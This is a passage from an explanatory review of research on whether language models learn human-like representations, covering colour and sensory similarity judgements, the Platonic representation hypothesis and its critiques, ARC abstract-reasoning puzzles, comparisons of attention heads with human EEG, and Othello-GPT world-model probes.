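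Hume held that simple ideas are copies of sense impressions, but he admitted one exception. Suppose a man has seen every shade of blue except one. Hume thought that if the man saw the other shades arranged from darkest to lightest, he would notice a gap and could imagine the missing shade. Frank Jackson (1982) described a more extreme case. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. Jackson argued that she would still learn what it is like to see red when she first saw a ripe tomato. He concluded that some facts are not physical, though he later changed his mind. Other philosophers reply that Mary gains an ability, such as picturing red, rather than learning a new fact.

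Similarity tests measure knowledge of how qualities relate, not of what they are like. Even in her room, Mary could say that orange is closer to red than to green. Imagine red, yellow, green and blue evenly spaced around a circle. If every hue moved round by a quarter-turn, so that red looked the way yellow does now, yellow the way green does and so on, all the distances would stay the same. Human colour space is less symmetrical than this, since the strongest yellows are light and the strongest blues are dark. A text that mentioned this would rule out the quarter-turn, but only by adding another relation. Even if a language model matched people's colour judgements perfectly, the match would not show whether it had any experience of red.

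### Colour and sound in words

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether three text-only models, including BERT, capture how colours relate to one another. They placed 18 common colour words in sentences such as "the skirt is red" and averaged each word's vectors across the sentences. They compared the similarities between the words with the similarities between the colours in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance approximates how different two colours look. In BERT's best layer, the rank correlation was 0.24. By the measure they used, this means that BERT and CIELAB agreed on which of two pairs of colours was more alike about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

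They also trained a linear probe to predict where a colour sample lies in the CIELAB colour space. Its input was an average of the vectors for the words that 51 people had used to name the sample. The share of the variation it explained was up to 0.78 higher than for a shuffled control. But the test samples had the same 18 names as the training samples, so the probe could learn roughly where each name belongs regardless of how the model had arranged the words. Simple counts of which words occur near each other scored 0.70 to 0.72. The modest rank correlation is better evidence that the models had picked up colour similarity from text.

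Asking a model for its judgements gives much higher figures. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate how similar pairs of stimuli were from text descriptions, after seeing three human ratings as examples. The best correlations with human ratings were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbre of musical instruments. The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because two halves of the human data correlated at only 0.46. The models also rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do.

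Some of the descriptions made the task easier. The colours were given as codes such as #FF0000, which specify the amounts of red, green and blue, so a model could work out part of the answer by arithmetic. GPT-4 explained its pitch ratings by referring to octaves and frequency ratios, which someone could learn about from a book on music theory. Arithmetic is a weaker explanation for how GPT-4 named colours in Russian. When Marjieh and colleagues asked it to name the same colour codes in that language, it separated light blue (*goluboy*) from dark blue (*siniy*) roughly where Russian speakers do.

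Learning from text can also lead to human-like judgements about objects. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave Llama 3 70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked it for the word. The model's vectors for its answers predicted 52 per cent of people's odd-one-out choices about the THINGS pictures, a little over halfway from chance to the noise ceiling.

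*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a related study by Changde Du and colleagues (2025), who gave two models the odd-one-out task for the THINGS objects. The models were ChatGPT-3.5, which works from text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. Du and colleagues summarised each model's choices by the method Hebart used for people. The resulting dimensions were easy to label and corresponded closely to the human ones. They also matched activity in brain areas that respond to faces and to places. Because the method favours dimensions that are easy to label, the match with people is stronger evidence than the ease of labelling.

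### Smelling a flower, moving a torso

People often write about the names and well-known uses of objects, but less about what it is like to handle or smell them. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales. These included how pleasant a thing is, how much people experience it by smell, and how much they experience it through actions of the torso. For each model and scale, the researchers tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another.

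| Kind of scale | Examples | Comparisons in which the model did no worse than another person |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory | Pleasantness, size, ease of imagining | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | Smell, touch, hearing | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | Hand or arm, torso | 2 of 20 |

This test is lenient because a model's ratings can resemble an average, without the quirks of individual people. The failures on sensory and motor scales are therefore more informative than the successes elsewhere. Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest that the motor results may arise because people seldom describe movements in writing, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

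GPT-4, which had learned from images as well as text, accounted for all six successes on sensory and motor scales. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) also found that larger models' ratings were closer to people's, although GPT-4o rated hearing, touch and bodily sensation higher than people did.

Newer models still differ from people when nobody tells them which features matter. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models abstract nouns and asked for whatever properties or situations came to mind. A person might answer "art" with a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe. They sorted the answers into four kinds: sensory and motor, emotional, social, and verbal association. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did. Across 293 nouns, no model's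 mix of answers correlated with people's above 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97.

Yet when Chlapanis and colleagues asked models directly to rate how strongly each of 751 nouns relates to colour, taste, emotion and eleven other dimensions, the best model scored 0.76, against a human ceiling of 0.89. Larger models were better at this rating task but not at listing properties. The models evidently encode a lot about how concepts relate to experience, but use it differently from people.

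### What pictures add

Xu, Peng and colleagues tested two pairs of models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text, and their successors, GPT-4 and Gemini, also learned from images. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), ratings of how visual a thing is correlated with people's ratings at 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. GPT-4 tended to improve more over GPT-3.5 on scales more closely related to vision. How closely a scale was related to vision accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across scales, but only 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's.

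Images may not be the reason GPT-4 matched people better than GPT-3.5 did, since the two models also differed in many other ways. Marjieh and colleagues found no special benefit for colour. GPT-4's correlation with human judgments exceeded the average of the two older models by 0.15 for colour and by 0.16 for both pitch and taste, which it is unlikely to have learned about from images. Richer training text may explain much of the improvement.

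Images matter when a task requires distinctions that captions rarely mention. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025), vision-language models rated the similarity of 64,620 pairs of rock photographs. Sanders and colleagues turned the ratings into an eight-dimensional space, which they rotated and stretched to fit the human one. GPT-4o's dimensions correlated with the human dimensions at about 0.93 for lightness, 0.86 for grain size and 0.91 for shininess, but only 0.32 for red versus green. With ten dimensions, the red-green correlation rose to 0.80, so GPT-4o's ratings did contain this information, but it was spread over more dimensions.

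The spaces from GPT-4o and Llama 4 even predicted how people sort rocks better than a space made from people's own similarity ratings. The human space was noisy because most pairs of rocks had only one or two ratings, so this result doesn't mean the models represent rocks in a more human way than people do.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If text and images can both lead to human-like similarities, perhaps all good networks are heading for the same representation. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that they are. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. On this view, photographs and sentences are different shadows of one world. The argument has four parts:

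1. As networks get better at a wide range of tasks, their representations become more alike.
2. This is true even of networks trained only on text and networks trained only on images.
3. The reason is that good networks learn the statistics of the world that produced both the text and the images.
4. As networks improve further, they will therefore converge on one representation.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. They also found that the better a language model predicts text, the more closely its similarities between items match those in vision networks. They suggest this happens because few representations serve many tasks well, larger networks are more likely to find them, and training favours simple solutions.

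The third premise has a mathematical argument behind it. Suppose the world is a series of separate events. How strongly two events *a* and *b* go together can be measured by

*K*(*a*, *b*) = ln [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))]

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur close together. If rain and umbrellas each have a probability of 0.1, and the probability of both is 0.03, then *K* is ln 3, or about 1.1. Independent events would give 0. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one word and exactly one picture, and that no two events share a word or a picture. The words then go together just as often as the pictures do, so *K* is the same for both. Huh and colleagues prove that certain networks, which learn to tell neighbouring items from random pairs, end up with similarities equal to *K* plus a constant. Under these assumptions, a text network and an image network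 would represent the same similarities.

Real captions don't work this way, because one caption fits many photographs. Huh and colleagues also grant that no picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". The proof shows how convergence could happen, but whether it does happen has to be measured.

### Counting shared neighbours

To compare a text network with an image network, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others nearest to it in the image network. For its caption, they found the ten nearest captions in the language model, and then counted how many of the ten matched. *Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* is the average share that match:

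*S* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*N*<sub>*A*</sub>(*i*) ∩ *N*<sub>*B*</sub>(*i*)| / *k*

Here *n* is the number of items, *k* is the number of neighbours, and *N*<sub>*A*</sub>(*i*) and *N*<sub>*B*</sub>(*i*) are the neighbours of item *i* in the two networks. With *k* set to 2, the next table compares the toy image network from the first section with an imaginary language model. The language model ranks the same four things by similarity in the same way as the people in the earlier example.

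| Item | Two nearest in the image network | Two nearest in the language model | Share that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | Aeroplane, bat | Penguin, bat | 0.5 |
| Penguin | Bat, robin | Robin, bat | 1 |
| Bat | Robin, aeroplane | Robin, penguin | 0.5 |
| Aeroplane | Robin, bat | Bat, robin | 1 |

The overlap is 0.75, but each item has only three possible neighbours, so random choices would give 0.67. If only the nearest neighbour counts, the overlap falls to 0.25, below the 0.33 expected by chance. The score therefore depends heavily on how many neighbours count and how many items there are to choose from.

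With 1,024 items and ten neighbours, the score expected by chance is about 0.01. The highest score Huh and colleagues found between text and images was 0.16, which means that on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours were shared.

### Taking out the effect of size

Better language models tend to be bigger, and size alone can raise some similarity scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons. With a fixed number of items, longer vectors produce higher scores on measures such as CKA, even when the vectors are random. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

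Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeating the whole search for the best pair of layers. Doing this many times shows what scores unrelated data would produce. If *t* is the score that only 5 per cent of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

*s*′ = max[(*s* − *t*) / (1 − *t*), 0]

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

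Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are near each other, but not on overall geometry. They call this the *Aristotelian* hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

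*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important contrast is between which items are related and how strongly they are related, rather than between local and global structure. Neighbour overlap depends only on the first, whereas CKA depends on both. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It finds each network's *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that joins all the items together, and counts how many links two networks' trees have in common. This overlap also generally grew with model size.

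They then gave each shared link or neighbour less credit the more the two networks disagreed about its length:

*w* = e<sup>−|ln *D*<sub>*A*</sub> − ln *D*<sub>*B*</sub>| / τ</sup>

If the distances are 0.50 and 0.55, the credit is 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and almost zero when τ is 0.01. Stricter settings lower any score, so You et al. rely more on the trend. As they required closer agreement about distance, bigger models lost their advantage, both for neighbours and for trees.

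The result about distances fits what Gröger and colleagues found. The claim of global agreement is less secure, because a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. This may be why tree overlap and neighbour overlap correlated at 0.97 across the model pairs.

### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

Both of these studies used the same 1,024 pictures and captions as Huh and colleagues. In a collection that small, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. If the collection contains only two cars, each will probably be the other's nearest neighbour in both an image network and a language model. In a larger collection, a car's nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle in the image network, and a caption about the same make of car in the language model.

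Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by searching larger collections for the neighbours of the same 1,024 items. Overlap among ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with the original collection to 0.008 with 15 million items, and overlap for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently.

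Some drop is to be expected, because matching the ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million items is much harder than matching ten out of 1,024. But two networks that both learned from text, or both from images, agreed far more than a text network and an image network did, with overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement between text and images held steady. Ten is about 1 per cent of 1,024, so the original evidence, including the neighbour agreement that remained after the correction for size, concerns coarse groupings.

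The trend has also weakened in newer language models. The earlier results would predict that models that do better on tests of reasoning and general knowledge agree more with vision networks, but among newer models this is no longer so. The trend partly continues on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction.

### Whether brains join in

If brains also model the same world, better networks should resemble brains more closely. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, checked this prediction against 25 fMRI studies and concluded that the evidence broadly supports it. Larger language models mostly predicted brain activity better than smaller ones.

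However, 22 of the studies fitted a regression from the model to the brain, and longer vectors give a regression more variables to predict from. One of the studies, by Lin and colleagues, compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size. After they accounted for vector length, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Another, by Hosseini and colleagues, found that a model trained on 100 million words predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. If the match with the brain levels off that early, further improvements in language models do little to bring them closer to the brain.

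Networks can also become like one another without becoming like people. Chlapanis and colleagues had models from different companies list properties of abstract nouns, and the models' answers resembled one another more than they resembled people's.

### How much agreement would be enough

Huh and colleagues anticipated several of these problems. They left open whether a score of 0.16 means strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most of the difference unexplained. They also suggested that text and images may converge only as far as they carry the same information. The best defence of the hypothesis is that it concerns where networks are heading, and low overlap today may reflect short captions and limited models. In their test, more detailed captions raised the agreement.

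This risks letting any shortfall be blamed on missing information. To measure the effect of better descriptions, Koepke and colleagues used captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. It reached 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between vision networks when measured by RSA, and 83 to 92 per cent when measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest distinctions.

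They conclude that text and image networks share coarse categories but arrange the details differently. One result fits that conclusion less well: within single classes of photograph, where only details can differ, RSA between text and images reached 77 to 85 per cent of the level for vision networks. An AI model wrote the captions, so they may lack details that a more careful description would include.

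Shared coarse structure would be enough for a modest version of the hypothesis, in which good networks learn to separate animals from vehicles whether they are trained on words or pictures. It doesn't amount to a single representation, because networks that share these broad categories can still differ in the finer distinctions within them.

Even the coarse agreement may not come from divisions in reality itself. Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks share a structure but reject the Platonic explanation. They point out that the structure could come from the learning methods, the way human brains process information, or the conditions on Earth under which all the data arose. People took the photographs and wrote the sentences, so both kinds of data reflect distinctions that people care about.

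Koepke and colleagues propose a direct test of how much information text and images share. One system describes a picture in words, and another tries to rebuild the picture from that description alone. If fewer than a thousand words were enough to rebuild it exactly, missing information could no longer explain why the networks' representations differ.

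## Abstract patterns and rules

After the words "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", most people would expect "risk". After three stars, a moon and three more stars, they would expect a moon. Both sequences follow the pattern AAABAAA, which continues with B whatever A and B are. Recognising this takes *relational abstraction*.

A system can give the right answer, state the rule that a person would state, or represent the rule internally in the same way across languages and formats. Doing one of these doesn't guarantee that it can do the others. For example, a system that always picks the symbol that has appeared only once will correctly continue AAABAAA with B and ABBCABB with C. It will fail on ABBAABB, which continues with A, because no symbol appears only once.

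### Puzzles with coloured grids

The best-known test of relational abstraction is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet based the puzzles on core knowledge, including notions of objects, number and space.

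AI systems now solve most of these puzzles. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the original set and 90.4 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won the main prize in an annual competition with a system that solved 91.25 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 without internet access, as the winning team announced in *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The previous year's winner scored 24.03 per cent, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

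ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. When it came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The scoring squares the ratio of a person's number of actions to the model's, so a model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1 per cent.

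By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That test used ARC Prize's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and lets it keep notes. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own harness. Scores therefore depend on the harness as well as the model.

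Success on one kind of puzzle may also carry over only partly to others. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

### Right answers from unintended rules

We can't tell from these scores which rule a model followed. ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 puzzles, makes this easier to study because each puzzle tests one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". In early tests, people solved 91 per cent of the puzzles and GPT-4 solved 25 per cent, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023).

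In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three later models for both an answer and a rule in words. The models received the grids as text, with an arbitrary digit for each colour. The researchers judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that also fitted the examples, or one that didn't fit. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule happened to fit the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 got it right by listing the digits that occurred least often and choosing the second smallest.

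OpenAI's o3 solved 76 per cent of the puzzles at the first attempt, compared with 73 per cent for people. But about 27 per cent of o3's right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's right answers.

The size of this gap is uncertain because the researchers could not classify the rules behind roughly 19 per cent of people's right answers. If all of those answers relied on unintended rules, the human figure would be 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true figure could well be higher than 7 per cent. People also saw the puzzles as pictures, in which colours have no numerical order. Nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts if they saw digits.

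A model's stated rule may also differ from the process that produced its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the answer followed the stated rule in over 90 per cent of the cases they checked, so the rules are reasonable evidence of that process. But the rules were not very stable. When the researchers ran the models three times on 48 puzzles, the three rules for a puzzle fell into the same class in only about 55 per cent of cases.

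When the puzzles were shown as pictures instead of digits, accuracy underestimated what the models had understood. o3 produced the right grid for 29 per cent of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent.

Someone who understands a rule can usually do more with it than apply it once. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, therefore gave five models five further tasks for each ARC puzzle:

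- write a program that carries out the rule;
- tell valid examples from invalid ones;
- make a new example;
- repair a faulty example;
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

The models solved between 63 and 89 per cent of the ordinary puzzles, but passed all five further tasks for only 21 to 58 per cent of them. Some of this drop is to be expected, since a model with an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each task would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. More revealingly, the models often contradicted a rule they had just written down correctly. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five tasks between 1 and 8 per cent of the time. The researchers did not formally test people on these tasks, so the results are better evidence that the models grasp the rules inconsistently than that people grasp them much better.

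Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested consistency more simply, using 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of the openly available models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 per cent of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent. It did well on concepts such as "centre" (83 per cent) and poorly on "same and different" (36 per cent).

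### One relation in several formats

Mondorf and colleagues also looked for the rules in the model's activations. After the model had read a puzzle's examples, they checked how often its activations were closer to those for a puzzle of the same kind than to those for a puzzle of a different kind. Chance is 50 per cent. In layer 39, the figure was 73 per cent for puzzles that shared an operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and 64.5 per cent for puzzles that shared a ConceptARC concept. The model seems to group puzzles more by operation than by the concept a person would name. The researchers point out that this doesn't show that the model uses the grouping to find its answers.

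In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) separated these two questions by studying *attention heads*, the parts that carry out attention side by side in each layer of a transformer. They gave four language models examples of seven relations between words, such as opposites, plurals and causes. Each relation came in three formats: English questions, questions in another language and multiple choice.

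To find the heads that drive the answer, they used patching:

1. Give the model a proper prompt, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?", and record each head's output. Average this over many prompts for the same relation.
2. Give it a spoiled prompt, such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?", in which the examples no longer share a relation.
3. Replace one head's output with its recorded average, and measure how much the probability of "dirty" rises.

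If the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the head's effect is 0.15. The researchers averaged each head's effect over all relations and formats, then selected the heads with the highest averages. The sum of these heads' outputs is a *function vector*.

To find the heads that encode a relation the same way in every format, they used RSA. They compared the similarities between each head's outputs with an ideal table, which had a 1 for each pair of prompts with the same relation and a 0 for every other pair. A head scores highly if its outputs for opposites in English and French are alike, but its outputs for opposites and plurals in English are not. They summed the outputs of the best heads to form a *concept vector*.

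The two methods selected almost entirely different heads. In each model, the top 20 heads from one method included at most four of the top 20 from the other. Function vectors for the same relation were also nearly perpendicular when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice.

The difference shows when researchers add the vectors to a running model. In one test, the prompt mixed examples of opposites with examples of French translation and ended with "salty". The model leaned towards the French word *salé* and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2 per cent. The table shows what changed most when the researchers added a vector for opposites, depending on the format it came from:

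| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | "sweet" up 56 points | "sweet" up 49 points |
| French questions | Beginnings of French words, apparently *sucré* and *doux*, up 31 and 27 points | "sweet" up 54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket up 53 points | "sweet" up 35 points |

The function vector carried the format along with the relation, while the concept vector had much the same effect across formats. But concept vectors did little when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so they can apparently strengthen a relation the model has already detected but not start the task on their own. Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations, which their experiments don't distinguish. Concept heads may detect the relation while function-vector heads carry it out, or concept heads may belong to a separate backup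 mechanism.

### Brain waves and 17 language models

Some attention heads in a model may encode a pattern abstractly while others produce the answer, and either kind, both or neither could resemble the human brain. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities with patterns like AAABAAA.

The human data came from an earlier experiment with 25 adults. On each trial, they saw seven icons that followed one of eight patterns and chose the eighth icon from four options. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain waves (electroencephalography, or EEG) while a camera tracked their eyes. Each time a person's gaze settled on an icon, the researchers took the next 600 milliseconds of signal from 17 electrodes at the front of the head. They averaged these signals for each pattern and computed how much the averages differed between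 each pair of patterns. Eight patterns make 28 pairs, so the human side of the comparison consists of 28 numbers.

The 17 language models had between 3 and 72 billion weights. They received words or symbols in place of icons, after three solved examples of the same pattern, and had to answer at once without writing out any reasoning. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions ranged from 25 to 87.5 per cent. The researchers gave every attention head three scores:

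- *Brain score:* how well the differences between its outputs for the eight patterns correlate with the 28 human numbers.
- *Concept score:* how consistently it encodes a pattern across English words, German words and symbols, and across open questions and multiple choice.
- *Patching score:* how much it raises the probability of the right answer when patched into a spoiled prompt.

Brain scores were almost unrelated to patching scores. The correlation averaged 0.017 across the models and never exceeded 0.077. The correlation between brain scores and concept scores was somewhat higher on average, at 0.10, but ranged from −0.20 to 0.33. It was positive in every Llama model and negative in the Qwen models trained to follow instructions.

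The researchers then removed heads by setting their outputs to zero, starting with the highest-scoring, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Heads removed first | Largest loss beyond random removal (percentage points) | Share of all heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Concept heads | 20.7 | 19.5% |
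| Brain-like heads | 12.8 | 24.5% |

Removing function-vector heads hurt performance the most, as expected, since the researchers chose them for their effect on the answer. It is more informative that removing brain-like heads hurt far less, even when twice as many were removed. Still, averaged over the first 30 per cent of heads removed, removing brain-like heads hurt more than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models.

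Many of the brain-like heads fell into two groups. *Repetition heads* attend mostly to symbols that recur, and removing them reduced performance by up to 11.2 points more than removing random heads did. *Novelty heads* attend to the symbol that occurs only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. People tended to look at the same symbol, and the attention of novelty heads correlated with human gaze in every model, at 0.37 on average. Yet removing novelty heads usually harmed performance less than removing random ones.

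The match with gaze is hard to interpret because in five of the eight patterns, the symbol that occurs only once is also the right answer. People may have looked at it because it was unusual or because they were about to choose it. Accuracy is also less informative, because a model that always picked that symbol would get at least 62.5 per cent right without recognising any pattern. Llama-3.1-70B, the model the researchers studied most closely, scored 70.5 per cent.

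Pinier and colleagues list several other limits. The human numbers are a group average from one part of the scalp, weighted towards people with more usable recordings. The brain scores are probably noisy because they rest on only 28 numbers, which are not independent of one another, and noise would push their correlation with anything else towards zero. Noise affects the removal results less, but it would still have put some of the wrong heads near the top of the brain-like list. The change from icons to text also matters, because some of the brain signal presumably reflects looking at pictures.

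We also don't know whether people's answers depend on the recorded signal, which could reflect where they were looking or how hard they found the pattern. The study is therefore good evidence that a match with this signal poorly predicts which heads a model needs, but much weaker evidence that models and people solve the patterns differently.

### Soup on the table

People and models make similar mistakes, which is evidence that they do reason alike. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday problems with two possible answers. When soup is on the stove and Ali turns it on, people and models correctly answer that the soup gets warmer. When the soup is on the *table* and Ali turns on the stove, the intended answer is that the soup gets colder, but both often get this wrong.

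People averaged 71 per cent, and gemma-4-12b, the model that matched them best, averaged 61 per cent. Its results correlated with people's at 0.89 across kinds of problem. Both people and the model did better on compass directions when the landmark was a city than when it was a painting, although the rule is the same. A second group of people tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same problems again, which suggests that the mistakes were not just lapses of attention.

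Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning relies heavily on *pattern matching*, in which the whole situation, details included, brings an answer to mind. If people applied abstract rules regardless of content, as defenders of a language of thought would expect, swapping a city for a painting would make no difference. Lupyan had earlier found a similar effect with numbers. People who can state the rule for even numbers still sometimes mistake 798 for odd, and many who get it right call it "less even" than 400.

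To find out what makes the models' mistakes human-like, Studdiford and Lupyan changed single details of the problems and noted which units responded. Some units were more sensitive to content, such as which object was involved, and others to the abstract structure of the situation. Disturbing the content-sensitive units reduced the match with people more than disturbing the structure-sensitive units did.

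This doesn't contradict the brain-wave study. Pinier and colleagues measured how much accuracy depends on attention heads that resemble a brain signal, while Studdiford and Lupyan measured how much the models' resemblance to people in behaviour depends on units that respond to content. The second study has causal evidence only for the models, and its claim about people is based on the similarity between their errors and the models' errors. Some of those errors may come from the wording, since a reader could reasonably assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat the soup. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so they could pick up human mistakes without sharing the process behind them.

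The study also suggests that a model can be better at abstraction without being more human-like. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90 and 87 per cent, well above people, but their answers were less similar to people's than those of weaker models were.

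## World models and intuitive physics

To work out what happens to the soup when Ali turns on the stove, it helps to keep track of where the soup is, know what stoves do, and combine the two. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that people do this with a "small-scale model" of the world in their heads, which lets them try out actions before taking them. The model need not look like what it represents. Craik's example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that combines several regular motions much as the tides do.

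*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces how the idea entered AI through Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models and Marvin Minsky's work on knowledge structures called frames. Jürgen Schmidhuber later added a module, which he called the world model, to a control system and trained the module to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, sets three requirements for a world model. It needs an internal state that goes beyond the current input, the state has to change in a way that predicts what comes next, and it has to reflect the consequences of actions. An image classifier therefore has no world model, however good its categories are. A network can meet some of these requirements without the others, so it helps to separate three claims:

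| Claim | What the network does | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| State | Encodes the current situation, such as which pieces stand where | A probe does no better than on an untrained network, or editing the encoded state leaves the output unchanged |
| Dynamics | Encodes how one situation leads to the next | Given a state and an action, the network arrives at the wrong next state |
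| Use | Applies both to questions outside its training | Performance collapses when the question changes, for instance when a road is closed |

### Othello from move lists

Much of the debate began with Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the discs' current colours, which change with every move.

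In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. It received only the names of squares, encoded as 60 arbitrary symbols, with no information about the board, the colours of the pieces or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice in new games was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memory can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent when the researchers removed every training game that began with one particular opening move, which excluded a quarter of all possible games.

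They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time in the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained network. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time.

To test whether the network used this information, they adjusted its activations until the probe decoded a different colour for one square. They then compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. They worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, reducing the average from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence for the state claim, because the network can't have learned the legal moves for those boards from examples of them.

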